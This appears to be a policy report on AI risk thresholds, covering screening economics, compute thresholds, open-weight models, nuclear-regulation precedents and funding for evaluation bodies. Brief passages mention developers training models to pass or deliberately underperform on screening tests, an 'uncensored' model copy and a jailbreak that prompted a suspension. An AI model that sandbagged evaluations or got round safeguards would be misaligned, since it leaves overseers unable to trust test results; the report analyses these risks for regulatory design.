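AI companies already work in a similar way. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, describes two thresholds in sequence. The first is whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm. If it does, the developer then decides whether the model's safeguards make it acceptable to deploy.

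The amount of computation needed to screen a model depends on the test. Researchers found that HELM, a large collection of question-and-answer tests from Stanford University, could be run with 100 to 200 times less computation and still rank models in nearly the same order. For tests in which a model works through a long task, as in hacking, the largest comparable reduction is a factor of two to 3.5. Ranking models is also easier than screening them, because a short test may put 100 models in the right order without showing which are above a legal limit.

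Suppose a regulator screens 100,000 models, of which 20 exceed the limit. The screen misses 5% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These figures are invented.

| | Above the limit | Below the limit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 1,000 | 1,019 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 98,980 | 98,981 |
| Total | 20 | 99,980 | 100,000 |

At $36,000 each, full evaluations of the 1,019 flagged models would cost about $37 million. If the screen cost $100 per model, the total would be about $47 million, compared with $3.6 billion for fully evaluating every model. Fewer than 2% of the flagged models would be dangerous, so a flag should lead to further testing, not a ban.

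If the screen wrongly flagged 5% of safe models instead of 1%, the regulator would have to spend $144 million on about 4,000 more evaluations. If it missed 25% of dangerous models instead of 5%, the regulator would save a little money, but five dangerous models would get through. A regulator with a tight budget would therefore be tempted to make the screen more lenient, and the harm might not show for years.

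The false-alarm rate is fairly easy to measure because safe models are plentiful, but the miss rate is much harder. By the rule of three, the screen would have to catch about 60 dangerous models without a miss to show that it misses fewer than 5%, and only 20 exist in this example. If it caught all 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. Fully evaluating models that passed would hardly help, because a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 1% chance of including the one the screen missed.

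A regulator could get more test cases by having a secure laboratory create dangerous models, for instance by fine-tuning existing ones. The results would show only whether the screen catches the kinds of danger the laboratory thought of. Misses may also come in groups. If all 20 dangerous models were copies of the same original, the screen might catch every one or none, so an average of 19 caught would be misleading. Developers who knew what the screen contained could also train their models to pass it.

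### Compute as the first filter

Some existing laws screen models by training compute, applying only to those above a certain amount. This screen requires no testing and exempts almost everyone who publishes on Hugging Face. But Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that it misses small models with dangerous abilities and flags large harmless ones.

Better algorithms make the misses more common every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated from Meta's original LLaMA models that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of five a year, with a 95% confidence interval from two to ten. At the central rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about 17 months:

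$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 5} \approx 1.4\text{ years}$$

It would take one year at one end of the interval and more than three years at the other. To keep catching models with the same dangerous ability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold at a rate nobody can state precisely.

Distillation is a faster way to get a capable model under a compute threshold. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model acquires much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes this as separating what a model can do from its original training run. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models from its data for a similar reason. A law could add the large model's compute to the small one's total, but companies don't always disclose or even track how much they used.

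Fine-tuning also takes little compute, typically less than 1% of the amount used for the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The paper quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk."

Models can also do more when they use more computation on each task, as AISI's tests with larger token budgets showed. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing compute thresholds and found that none imposes a duty based on computation at the time of use. How much of this computation a user can buy depends on the price. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news article on the platform's autumn figures, lists GLM-5.2, an open model from Zhipu AI, at $4.40 per million tokens of output and Claude Fable 5 at $50. An attacker with a fixed budget could buy about 11 times as many tokens from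 GLM-5.2, which might make up for some of the difference in ability.

Compute could become harder to observe as well as less informative. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains that a training threshold works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters of chips and if models below the threshold stay harmless. The first condition fails if developers learn to spread one training run over many small sites. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the size at which monitoring starts, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious data traffic. A skilled operator might still avoid detection, and lower limits would make monitoring more intrusive.

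Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a threshold can serve as a filter without measuring risk. The Frontier Model Forum considers compute useful "at best" for picking out models that deserve a closer look. A false alarm then leads to one unnecessary evaluation, and regulators can revise the threshold. Training also still sets limits that computation at the time of use can't always overcome. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that extra computation on each task is often more efficient than more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), but adds that such training can make a model capable of tasks it couldn't have done before with any amount of computation at the time of use.

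This defense holds for abilities that nobody has seen before. The largest training runs will probably produce those first, and a compute filter is a good way to make sure someone tests them. The filter doesn't work for abilities already known to be dangerous, because smaller models later acquire them while staying below the threshold. A threshold meant to catch only the most advanced models has to rise as companies train larger ones, but one meant to catch a fixed level of danger has to fall. If that threshold fell by a factor of five a year, it would drop from 10^26 operations to below 10^24 in three years, and far more models would be above it.

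A fixed risk limit therefore needs a second filter that tests what a model can do. If a compute filter missed four of the 20 dangerous models in the earlier example, and a short test missed 5% of those four, only 0.2 dangerous models would get past both on average. This assumes that the two filters' errors are independent, which is optimistic. A small distilled model would get past the compute filter, and if its developer had trained it to do badly on the short test, it would get past both.

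### Models that nobody can recall

Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so a regulator has to judge an open model once, before release, and account for anything people may later do with it.

Safeguards should count for little in that judgment. In late October, Hugging Face's trending list included an "uncensored" copy of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model. The copy's last update came one day after the original's, so a judgment that relied on the original's refusals would have been out of date almost at once. The estimate also needs a larger safety margin than one for a closed model, because better tools and cheaper computation will continue to improve what people can get out of the weights.

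Popularity is a poor guide to which open models need testing. The AI Wire reports that 1.5% of the entries on Hugging Face account for 99.2% of downloads. Testing only those entries could miss dangerous models, because download counts indicate little about a model's abilities and an attacker needs only one copy. Models with fewer than a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) make up 83% of all downloads, and models with more than 100 billion make up 1%.

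Exempting open models would soon undo a limit on closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models match closed ones after about 4.4 months, as measured by the length of task they can complete. If regulators stopped companies from offering a dangerous ability online but ignored downloadable weights, the public would probably have it within half a year. Testers who find a dangerous ability in a closed model can use the delay to prepare a screen for it before open models catch up.

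Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, which may not cooperate with a foreign regulator. Testing a model doesn't always require the developer's cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 that METR made without DeepSeek's involvement. But an outsider can test the weights only after the developer has published them. A government could then order domestic platforms to remove a model that failed, though people who had already downloaded it would still have it.

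Blocking an open model can also hinder defenders. After the summer's breach, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the attack code with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. They finished the analysis with a compressed copy of GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own computers.

One compromise is to require the developer of a powerful open model to offer it online first. If several months of use revealed nothing that raised the risk estimate above the threshold, the developer could publish the weights. This would delay users' access to the weights, and the trial would reveal only the kinds of misuse that people attempted while the developer could watch.

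### Models that change or never leave the company

Developers also alter closed models after testing, by training them further, rewriting their standing instructions or connecting them to new tools. Retesting after every change would be impractical, so a rule has to set how large a change must be to require a new test. Suppose a developer must retest whenever a model's ability rises by 10%. Five updates of 9% each would raise it by 54% without triggering a test. The regulator can prevent this by measuring each change from the last full evaluation instead of from the last update.

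A verdict can also go out of date when the model stays the same. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) describes a U.S. government order in June that effectively suspended access to Claude Fable 5 worldwide. Another company had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and told officials. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. Sexton, of the think tank Third Way, argues that review of frontier models should be mandatory and continue after release, and that decisions should expire and be reversible. Such a rule would need to state in advance what new evidence reopens a case. A jailbreak that works once on a harmless question should count for less than one that reliably unlocks help with an attack.

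Many rules take effect when a developer releases a model, but a company may use a powerful model internally for months before release. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents inside AI companies were completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, at least where progress was easy to check. Such agents can have access to the company's code and computers, so the public may be at risk before anyone outside the company has used the model.

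For internal models, a law could require an evaluation when training passes a certain amount of compute, or before a model first works as an agent on the company's own systems. The second trigger is more directly tied to the danger. Neither would have been enough to prevent the Hugging Face breach, which began during an evaluation, so the law would also have to require secure conditions for evaluations.

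Access is a much bigger problem than the number of models. METR's assessment depended on the four companies volunteering their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. A regulator would need a legal right to the same material and a way to find out about unannounced models. It would also have to work faster than METR, which examined the models the companies had between mid-February and mid-March and published its findings in May. By then, any of the companies could have been using a newer model.

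### The burden on small developers

Evaluation costs depend mainly on the test, not on the developer's budget. Benchmark tests costing $36,000 add less than 0.1% to the cost of a model that a company spends $50 million to train, but they more than quadruple the cost of a university group's $10,000 fine-tuning project. PaperBench, in which a model tries to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500 per evaluation, and OpenAI built a cheaper version because many groups couldn't afford the full one.

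The danger of a model doesn't depend on its maker's income, so it makes more sense to keep the same risk limit for everyone than to exempt small developers altogether. A small team can distill or fine-tune a capable model cheaply, and a large company that wanted to avoid a test could have a smaller partner publish the model. A full exemption would be simple, and the FRONTIER Act partly adopts one by tying its heavier duties to revenue and spending. A better way to help small developers is to relax the requirements that do depend on size, such as annual audits and published frameworks.

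Screening would spare most small developers the cost of a full evaluation. In the example of 100,000 models, the developer of a safe model has a 1% chance of a false alarm, so full evaluation costs an average of only $360 per safe model. But the 1% who get a false alarm would each pay $36,000, and some would abandon a harmless project. A charge of about $470 on every model would cover both the screen and the full evaluations, so no developer would have to pay $36,000 for a false alarm.

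Even $470 would be too much for most of the models people upload. According to The AI Wire, 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and few hobbyists would pay that much to share a compressed copy with so few people. If the original model's test result also applied to its copies, developers would pay only when they trained a new model or changed an existing one more than the testers had allowed for.

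## How research results would change the threshold

A legislature's risk limit reflects how much harm people will accept. The test score at which a model fails depends on both that limit and how well analysts can estimate harm. New evidence could therefore raise or lower the score every year, even if the limit stayed the same for decades.

### From a study to a passing score

The link between the two is the safety margin, the distance a regulator keeps between the legal limit and the estimate it will accept, to allow for error. If the upper estimate of a model's risk is *k* times the central one, the model passes only if

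$$\text{central estimate} < \frac{T}{k}$$

where *T* is the legal limit. Research that reduces *k* therefore shrinks the margin and lets models with higher central estimates pass.

In an invented example, the limit is $1 billion of harm a year. A model scores 63 out of 100 on a hacking test, and analysts' central estimate of its harm is $0.5 billion a year. Because the evidence is poor, their upper estimate is ten times higher, at $5 billion, so the model fails. The regulator can accept only central estimates below $0.1 billion, which is a margin of $0.9 billion below the limit. If research reduces the factor from 10 to 1.5, the upper estimate falls to $0.75 billion and the model passes. The regulator can then accept central estimates below about $0.67 billion, which reduces the margin to about $0.33 billion.

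To turn this into a passing score, suppose the central estimate is $0.1 billion for a model that scores 40, and the estimate doubles with every ten extra points.

| | Central estimate for the model | Factor | Upper estimate | Highest passing score | Result for a score of 63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the research | $0.5 billion | 10 | $5 billion | 39 | Fails |
| Research narrows the range | $0.5 billion | 1.5 | $0.75 billion | 67 | Passes |
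| Research narrows the range and raises the central estimate | $0.8 billion | 1.5 | $1.2 billion | 60 | Fails |

The limit is $1 billion in every row. In the last row, analysts know much more than before, but they have learned that the model is more dangerous than they thought, so the model still fails. If they had found that harm was eight times higher at every score, the highest passing score would have dropped to 37, and a model that scored 39 would have lost its approval.

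A developer whose model fails for lack of evidence therefore can't assume that research will get it approved. If there is a 5% chance that the true harm is above the upper estimate, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, then before the research there is about a 31% chance that the model's true harm exceeds $1 billion. In those cases, good research would confirm the refusal.

Reducing the factor from 10 to 1.5 would also take a lot of work. In SaferAI's cyber risk models, Murray and colleagues found that the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed similar amounts of uncertainty. If each of the four could independently be off by a factor of three in either direction, the total could be off by a factor of nine. Knowing one of them perfectly would reduce that factor only to 6.7, and knowing three perfectly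 would still leave a factor of three. To reduce it to 1.5, researchers would have to know all four to within about 22%.

### A precedent in reactor cooling

American nuclear regulators have changed a safety margin in response to research. If a reactor loses its cooling water, emergency systems must keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200°F. The rules of January 1974 set that limit and required companies to calculate the temperature with deliberately pessimistic assumptions, because nobody knew how well the emergency systems would work.

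Over the next decade, governments and industry spent more than $1.5 billion finding out, according to a draft staff paper attached to Minners's *Proposed Revision to the ECCS Rule and Draft Regulatory Guide* (1985). Temperatures in simulated accidents at one test facility were more than 600°F lower than the required method predicted. The pessimistic calculations were forcing some plants to run at lower power than they safely could, and the staff thought this was costing the country several hundred million dollars a year.

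The staff considered five options, from leaving the rule alone to allowing realistic calculations but lowering the 2,200°F limit to cover the uncertainty. The final rule, in the Federal Register (1988), kept the limit and allowed realistic calculations as long as companies estimated their uncertainty and included it when comparing their results with the limit. The NRC accepted the 95th percentile as the upper estimate, a temperature that the true one had only a 5% chance of exceeding. Companies could also keep using the old method, and would if they didn't need the extra power.

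One critic argued that the change was illegal because its only purpose was to save money, and that there was nothing wrong with a large margin. The NRC replied that safety factors exist because of uncertainty and should shrink as uncertainty falls, and that unnecessary margins use resources that could improve safety elsewhere. The critic also objected that full-scale tests of one part of the cooling process were unfinished. The NRC went ahead because companies had to account for the remaining uncertainty with or without those results.

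Other findings favored industry, but the research also showed that one approved formula could overestimate how quickly heat leaves the fuel, making a reactor look safer than it was. The NRC removed the formula from its approved list but let companies keep it in existing calculations, because other pessimistic assumptions more than made up for the error. If a company's revisions to its calculation lowered the predicted temperature by 50°F or more, the company had to stop using the formula wherever the formula gave unsafe results.

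Research can change the engineering limit too. A preliminary draft of NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling System Requirements And Related Fuel Cladding Acceptance Criteria* revises the criteria for emergency cooling in response to new findings about how the tubes become brittle. The level of acceptable risk can still stay fixed, because a temperature limit on fuel is closer to a capability threshold than to a risk threshold. If the tubes fail more easily than engineers thought, the temperature limit has to fall to keep the public equally safe.

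Warren Minners, who reviewed the 1985 proposal for the NRC, supported it but called its treatment of uncertainty "a fatal flaw." The proposal did not specify how cautious a company's calculation had to be, so the staff would have had to decide case by case. An AI law with the same gap would leave developers and regulators to argue over which percentile to use after they had seen which models each choice would block.

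### What a study is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision is likely to turn out with a study than without it. In a second invented example, a model would bring $1 billion in benefits but has a 20% chance of being dangerous, in which case it would also cause $10 billion in harm. Approving it gives an expected net loss of $1 billion, so the regulator refuses and society gets neither the benefits nor the harm.

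If the regulator could find out for certain whether the model was dangerous, it would approve the model in the 80% of cases where it was safe. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth $0.8 billion. A real study makes mistakes. Suppose it detects 90% of dangerous models and clears 80% of safe ones. The regulator approves whatever the study clears, gaining $1 billion from each safe model and losing a net $9 billion on each dangerous one:

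$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times \$1\text{ billion} - 0.2 \times 0.1 \times \$9\text{ billion} = \$0.46\text{ billion}$$

The missed dangerous models make up only 2% of cases, but they reduce the study's value by $0.18 billion. A study that detected only 50% of dangerous models would be worth nothing, because a model it cleared would have a 13.5% chance of being dangerous, and the regulator should refuse any model above 10%. A study that clears 80% of safe models has to detect at least 64% of dangerous ones to be worth anything.

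The original study can also have no value for the regulator's decision when the danger is too unlikely. If the chance of danger were 1% instead of 20%, the regulator would approve the model without a study. A bad result would raise the chance to about 4%, which is still too low to change the decision, though the study might teach scientists a good deal.

The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used similar calculations to choose between toxicity tests. It starts with the expected cost of a decision made without testing, then subtracts the expected cost of one made after testing and the cost of the test itself (slides, EPA, 2023). A second set of slides (EPA, 2023) lists the calculation's inputs, including the target level of risk and the percentile used in the decision. Under a risk threshold, a study has value if it could move an upper estimate of risk across the limit. Nobody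 can fully calculate the value of AI safety research for that purpose until someone sets at least a provisional limit.

A study's timing matters as much as its accuracy. Suppose the benefits and harms in the example are spread evenly over the 12 months before a newer model replaces this one, and the regulator withholds the model during the study. A six-month study would lose half its value, leaving $0.23 billion. A one-month study that detects only 80% of dangerous models is worth about $0.26 billion, so the regulator should choose it.

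Research on chemicals has reached similar conclusions. EPA's *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP* compares a five-day animal study of changes in gene activity with the traditional two-year study. EPA presumed that the short study was less certain but still preferred it in most of its scenarios. *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty* found in its examples that making a test five times faster or cheaper could matter more than making it five times more certain. But uncertainty mattered about as much as time and cost when the decision depended on small differences in risk, as it would for an AI model close to the limit.

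People are usually already exposed to a chemical while scientists test it, so delay harms their health. The same would apply to an AI model that stayed on the market during a study. If the regulator withheld the model, users would go without its benefits until the study ended.

Someone must also be able to act on the findings. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a company that evaluated its AI agent continuously for five months. New findings arrived every two weeks, but the company changed the live system only three times. It may have bundled its fixes into a few releases. Still, a regulator that could revise its passing scores only once every few years would waste most of a rapid testing program.

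### Which research to fund first

Murray and colleagues recommend putting effort where the value of information is highest. They suggest looking for the quantity whose uncertainty most raises the upper estimate and the questions on which experts disagree most. For a limit of $1 billion a year on harm from cyberattacks, the six main kinds of research would probably rank as follows.

| Research | What it improves in the estimate | When the result goes out of date |
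|---|---|---|
| Audits of safeguards | Share of attackers who can use the model, and how much it helps them | With the next jailbreak or major update |
| Harm baselines | Attacks, success rates and losses without AI | After about a year |
| Incident reporting | Number of attackers and attempts with AI, and damage per attack | After about a year for the figures, but reports keep arriving |
| Expert panels | The link between test scores and harm | When models outgrow the test |
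| Uplift trials | Change in people's chance of success | Often by the time of publication |
| Realistic test environments | A model's chance of completing an attack | Within months, if leading models solve them |

Audits come first because their results alone could reverse a decision. Anterola and colleagues consider the evidence for their $67.9 billion Claude Mythos Preview estimate, described earlier, weakest on how much each release condition reduces attackers' access. SaferAI leaves safeguards out of its models, reasoning that determined attackers can still get around them. An audit would measure how often identity checks accept impostors, jailbreaks work and criminals take over legitimate accounts, and how well the developer protects the weights. Some of these figures may not be public for any company.

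The maximum acceptable level of attackers' exposure is about 0.7% of that under public access with the highest cybercrime baseline, and about 7.4% with the lowest. If the other inputs are right, better data on cybercrime could change the verdict only when an audit puts exposure between those two figures. But one good baseline would improve the estimate for every model, while each developer needs its own audit.

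A baseline has to be renewed regularly. Murray and colleagues warn that data more than a year old may not describe the current situation, because ransom payments and recovery costs can change sharply from year to year. Criminals also change their methods. The group Cl0p was known for locking victims' files as well as stealing data, but now increasingly only steals data. Researchers also have a reason to start soon, because crime without AI gets harder to observe as more criminals use AI.

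Incident reports would help answer the questions on which SaferAI's experts disagreed most, such as how many new criminals AI would attract and how often they would attack. Anterola and colleagues expect the reports required by the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 to be valuable for this. But incident reports arrive only after the harm, and they omit attacks that nobody detects or links to AI.

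Expert panels can estimate the effects of models that don't exist yet, which no trial can do, but they are less useful where data could answer the question. The human experts in SaferAI's study became less certain as the hypothetical model became more capable, so stronger models probably need a wider safety margin. The experts' answers also depend on a particular test, so a new panel has to meet once models become too capable for that test to measure.

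Test environments rank last only for this decision, because Anterola and colleagues' estimate for public access stays far above the limit whatever Mythos Preview scores on the simulated network. New environments are more valuable for detecting a dangerous ability early, or for measuring a kind of attack, such as phishing, that the estimate does not yet include a test for.

For biological weapons, uplift trials and expert panels would come first instead, because there are almost no past attacks from which to build a baseline. If success rates were the same as in the 2025 trial with 153 novices, a trial would need roughly 300 to 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Panels could estimate the later stages of an attack, though nobody could check their answers against real attacks. For loss of control, where the baseline is zero, incident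 reports and realistic tests of monitoring would be more useful than surveys of past harm.

A regulator could widen the safety margin as evidence ages. In the first invented example, suppose the factor of 1.5 grows by 25% a year unless someone repeats the research. The upper estimate would rise from $0.75 billion to $0.94 billion after one year and $1.17 billion after two, so the approval would lapse during the second year. The developer would then have a reason to keep the evidence current, and the regulator would not have to prove that it was out of date.

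### Who has to accept a result

One research team's finding is a weak basis for a rule that could block a product worth billions of dollars. Before a regulator uses a result, another team should be able to reproduce it. Very little AI safety research meets that standard. Nobody outside AISI had replicated the results from The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, when Anterola and colleagues proposed it as the basis for a common threshold. Other researchers can't repeat Anthropic's trials of how much its models help experts plan biological attacks.

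AI tests can become too easy for leading models in the time it takes to replicate them. Several companies had used Cybench by the time Anterola and colleagues considered it, which made it one of the better validated hacking tests, but it was already too easy for leading models. If regulators accepted only replicated tests that were still hard enough, they would sometimes have none. It would be more practical to validate a method for building and running tests, and then let evaluators replace the tasks without seeking approval again.

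The NRC's experience shows how a research finding can become part of a rule. A standing advisory committee and a second group of independent experts reviewed the NRC's method for estimating uncertainty. Both were generally favorable, but they noted that the NRC had not yet demonstrated the method on every kind of accident, and some reviewers doubted that it could. The NRC also asked for public comments and received 27 letters by the deadline. Similarly, a board of scientific advisers spent two days in July 2023 reviewing EPA's comparison of toxicity tests (EPA, 2024).

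Companies then needed to know what evidence would satisfy the regulator. NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989) lists acceptable models, data and ways of estimating uncertainty, and allows others that a company justifies with experiments. A calculation should predict the average of the experimental data, and any effect it leaves out should normally count as added uncertainty. This keeps all the caution visible in the safety margin, so nobody adds it several times or hides it in the inputs. The NRC also developed its own method to check companies' work independently.

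For AI, standards bodies could write much of this guidance, including how many attempts a test needs, what token budget to use and how to combine expert estimates. Ziosi and colleagues report that existing international standards for managing AI risk mainly address systems built for narrow purposes and largely predate frontier models. They also distinguish problems on which scientists disagree from those where companies fail to follow an agreed practice. A standard could fix the second kind fairly quickly, but using one to settle a scientific dispute, such as how well a benchmark score predicts an attacker's success, might lock in a mistake.

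Regulators also need a way to correct results they have already accepted. The NRC's 1988 rule requires companies to report every error in their calculations at least once a year, and within 30 days if the errors add up to more than 50°F in the predicted temperature. Errors in opposite directions are added together rather than canceled out, because two large errors that offset each other still show that the calculation is unreliable. An AI regulator could require similar reports when a model's upper estimate changes by more than a set amount.

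No existing body can do all of this for a threshold shared by all AI companies. Anterola and colleagues write that someone would need the power to demand audits and to penalize developers whose claims about safeguards don't hold up. They suggest that the EU's Code of Practice or a successor to California's SB 53 could provide that power. Until one does, each developer can largely decide for itself which research changes its threshold.

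## Who pays for safety evaluation research

Taxpayers, philanthropists and AI companies pay for safety evaluation research, but nobody is obliged to pay for the studies needed to set a legal threshold. The clearest published funding figures are for two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Developing a safety test and running it have very different costs. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, while a typical attempt on it by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. Once a test exists, any regulator or company can use it, so no single company has much reason to pay for building it. Running the test on a particular model is like crash-testing a car before selling it, so it is reasonable for the model's developer to pay.

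### What the American and British governments spend

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the spending agreement that Congress approved in January 2026, which gives CAISI "up to $10,000,000" and NIST's AI research at least $55 million. Congress protected NIST's general AI research more firmly than CAISI, because it set a minimum for the research but only a maximum for CAISI. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million in each of the two previous years.

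*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISI's current budget at $11 million and the Trump administration's request for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, at $28 million. The same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratory programs, which work with CAISI, from $844 million to $729 million.

Congress has not yet decided on CAISI's funding. It had passed none of its regular spending bills when the fiscal year began (The Vanguard USA, *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request*, 2026). The government is running on a stopgap law that expires on December 11 (The Vanguard USA, *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request*, 2026). Stopgap laws mostly continue the previous year's spending, so CAISI probably still has about $10 million.

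| Body and period | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Appropriated |
| CAISI, fiscal 2027 | $28 million | Requested by the administration |
| CAISI, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $20 million a year | In a bill that a House committee approved |
| CAISI, fiscal 2027 to 2029 | $100 million a year | In a discussion draft |
| AISI, 2025/26 | £66 million | Budgeted |
| AISI, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million a year | Planned |
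| AISI, additional money | £120 million | Announced in October 2026 |

AISI is much better funded. In October 2025, its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, published a four-year plan that gives it £240 million, an average of £60 million a year. That is over six times CAISI's budget. A footnote in the plan describes the funding as enough to maintain current operations (DSIT, 2025).

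A year later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI's testing, research and work on technical standards. If AISI spent it evenly over the existing four-year plan, its budget would rise by half, to £90 million a year. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology trade association techUK, welcomed the money, which techUK had asked for.

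AISI also pays outside researchers. SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* described a £5 million program with grants of up to £200,000, enough for 25 grants at that maximum. A £200,000 grant would pay for more than 1,000 attempts on Zero Energy, but only a small part of the cost of building another range or running a laboratory trial with hundreds of people.

### The proposal for $300 million

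The figure of $300 million over three years for CAISI comes from the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft of June 2, 2026. The draft proposed authorizing $100 million for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2029. Besides research, the money would have paid for administering the draft's disclosure rules and for licensing and supervising the private organizations that audit AI developers.

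FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that Obernolte and Trahan published the draft to get comments before introducing a bill. They then split it into 11 bills. The bill for CAISI, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), authorizes only $20 million a year through 2032. They put the rules for developers in the FRONTIER Act.

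The House Science Committee approved the CAISI bill on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million a year but withdrew it because he couldn't yet say what CAISI would need. In July he told a hearing that the right figure would probably be close to $100 million. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

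By mid-September the full House had not voted on any of the bills. Saxena reported that Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December, and this Congress ends in early January. Even if the bill passed with the larger amount, it would only authorize the spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate CAISI's money each year.

Even $100 million a year would be small compared with what companies spend on AI. The FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties begin at $10 billion in AI spending. CAISI's present budget is a thousandth of that, and the proposed $100 million would be a hundredth. Capital spending at the top AI companies in 2025 ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion each, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025).

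These ratios show that the industry could afford more research, but not how much is needed to set a threshold. The reactor-cooling research described earlier is a better guide. It cost roughly $150 million a year, unadjusted for inflation, and covered only one safety system. AI research would have to cover several kinds of harm, and much of it would need to be repeated.

In 2023, researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. That summer, OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team studying how to control superhuman AI, but it disbanded the team in May 2024. In 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed a much smaller contribution, 0.05% of AI capital spending, to pay only for independent assessments.

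### Taxes and fees

General taxation is a good way to fund the development of tests because everyone benefits from a good test, whichever company's model it is used on. Evaluators funded this way also don't lose income when a model fails. A government can also give its own staff the security clearances they need for some work on weapons and cyberattacks.

Public evaluators depend on politicians. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration removed "safety" from the name in June 2025, which officials said reflected a shift toward innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Congress has never passed a law establishing CAISI. Representative Jay Obernolte wants one because he thinks it is unhealthy for each administration to start a new agency.

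The purpose a government gives its evaluator can also create a conflict of interest. Under NIST's budget request, CAISI would test models for cyber and biological threats and speed up the worldwide adoption of American AI. An agency with both jobs might hesitate to report that a leading American model was too dangerous to sell.

Fees on developers would move the cost from taxpayers to the companies that create the risk. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, must by law recover nearly all of its budget, apart from some excluded activities, from the companies it regulates. It bills applicants for the hours its staff spend on their cases and charges operating plants an annual fee. A company can't withhold payment if it dislikes a decision.

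Obernolte and Trahan's draft would have let CAISI charge large developers and licensed auditors enough to recover its costs, but no more. The fees would have gone into a separate Treasury account that CAISI could draw on without waiting for Congress, which would have protected it from stopgap budgets. The recoverable costs included research, so the fees could have paid for new tests as well as supervision. The CAISI bill that followed contains no fees.

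The main difficulty is deciding how to divide the cost among companies. If ten companies split an annual cost of $100 million equally, each would pay $10 million. That is 2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the draft's threshold for a large developer, but only 0.1% for one with $10 billion. Fees proportional to revenue would avoid this disparity, but a company with modest revenue can still build a dangerous model that takes a lot of work to assess.

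Hourly billing disadvantages developers of new kinds of products, who pay more because their products raise more questions than familiar designs do. In 2024 Congress ordered the nuclear regulator to charge a lower hourly rate to applicants with advanced reactors. For AI, it would make more sense to fund the development of new tests through an annual charge on all large developers, and to bill each developer separately only for running those tests on its models.

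### A pooled fund and philanthropy

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so a company could not hire a lenient one or dismiss a strict one. It could start without a new law, by expanding the AI Safety Fund that the Frontier Model Forum already supports. They cite the precedent of TÜV, a German inspection association that business owners founded after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865.

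A contribution of 0.05% would cost each company about $10 million to $50 million a year, which Koivula and Tlaie compare to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. If all four companies in METR's first risk assessment contributed at that rate, the fund would receive between $38 million and $200 million a year.

If the contribution is based on capital spending, however, a developer that rents its computing power would pay little, because the cloud company buys the chips. Contributions based on the amount of computing used would be harder to avoid.

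A company that objects to an assessment can also put pressure on a voluntary fund by withholding its contributions. Companies outside the fund would benefit from its tests without paying for them. A law that made contributions compulsory would solve both problems, but the contributions would then effectively be a fee. A compulsory fund could still be useful if a government wanted neither politicians nor companies to choose the assessors.

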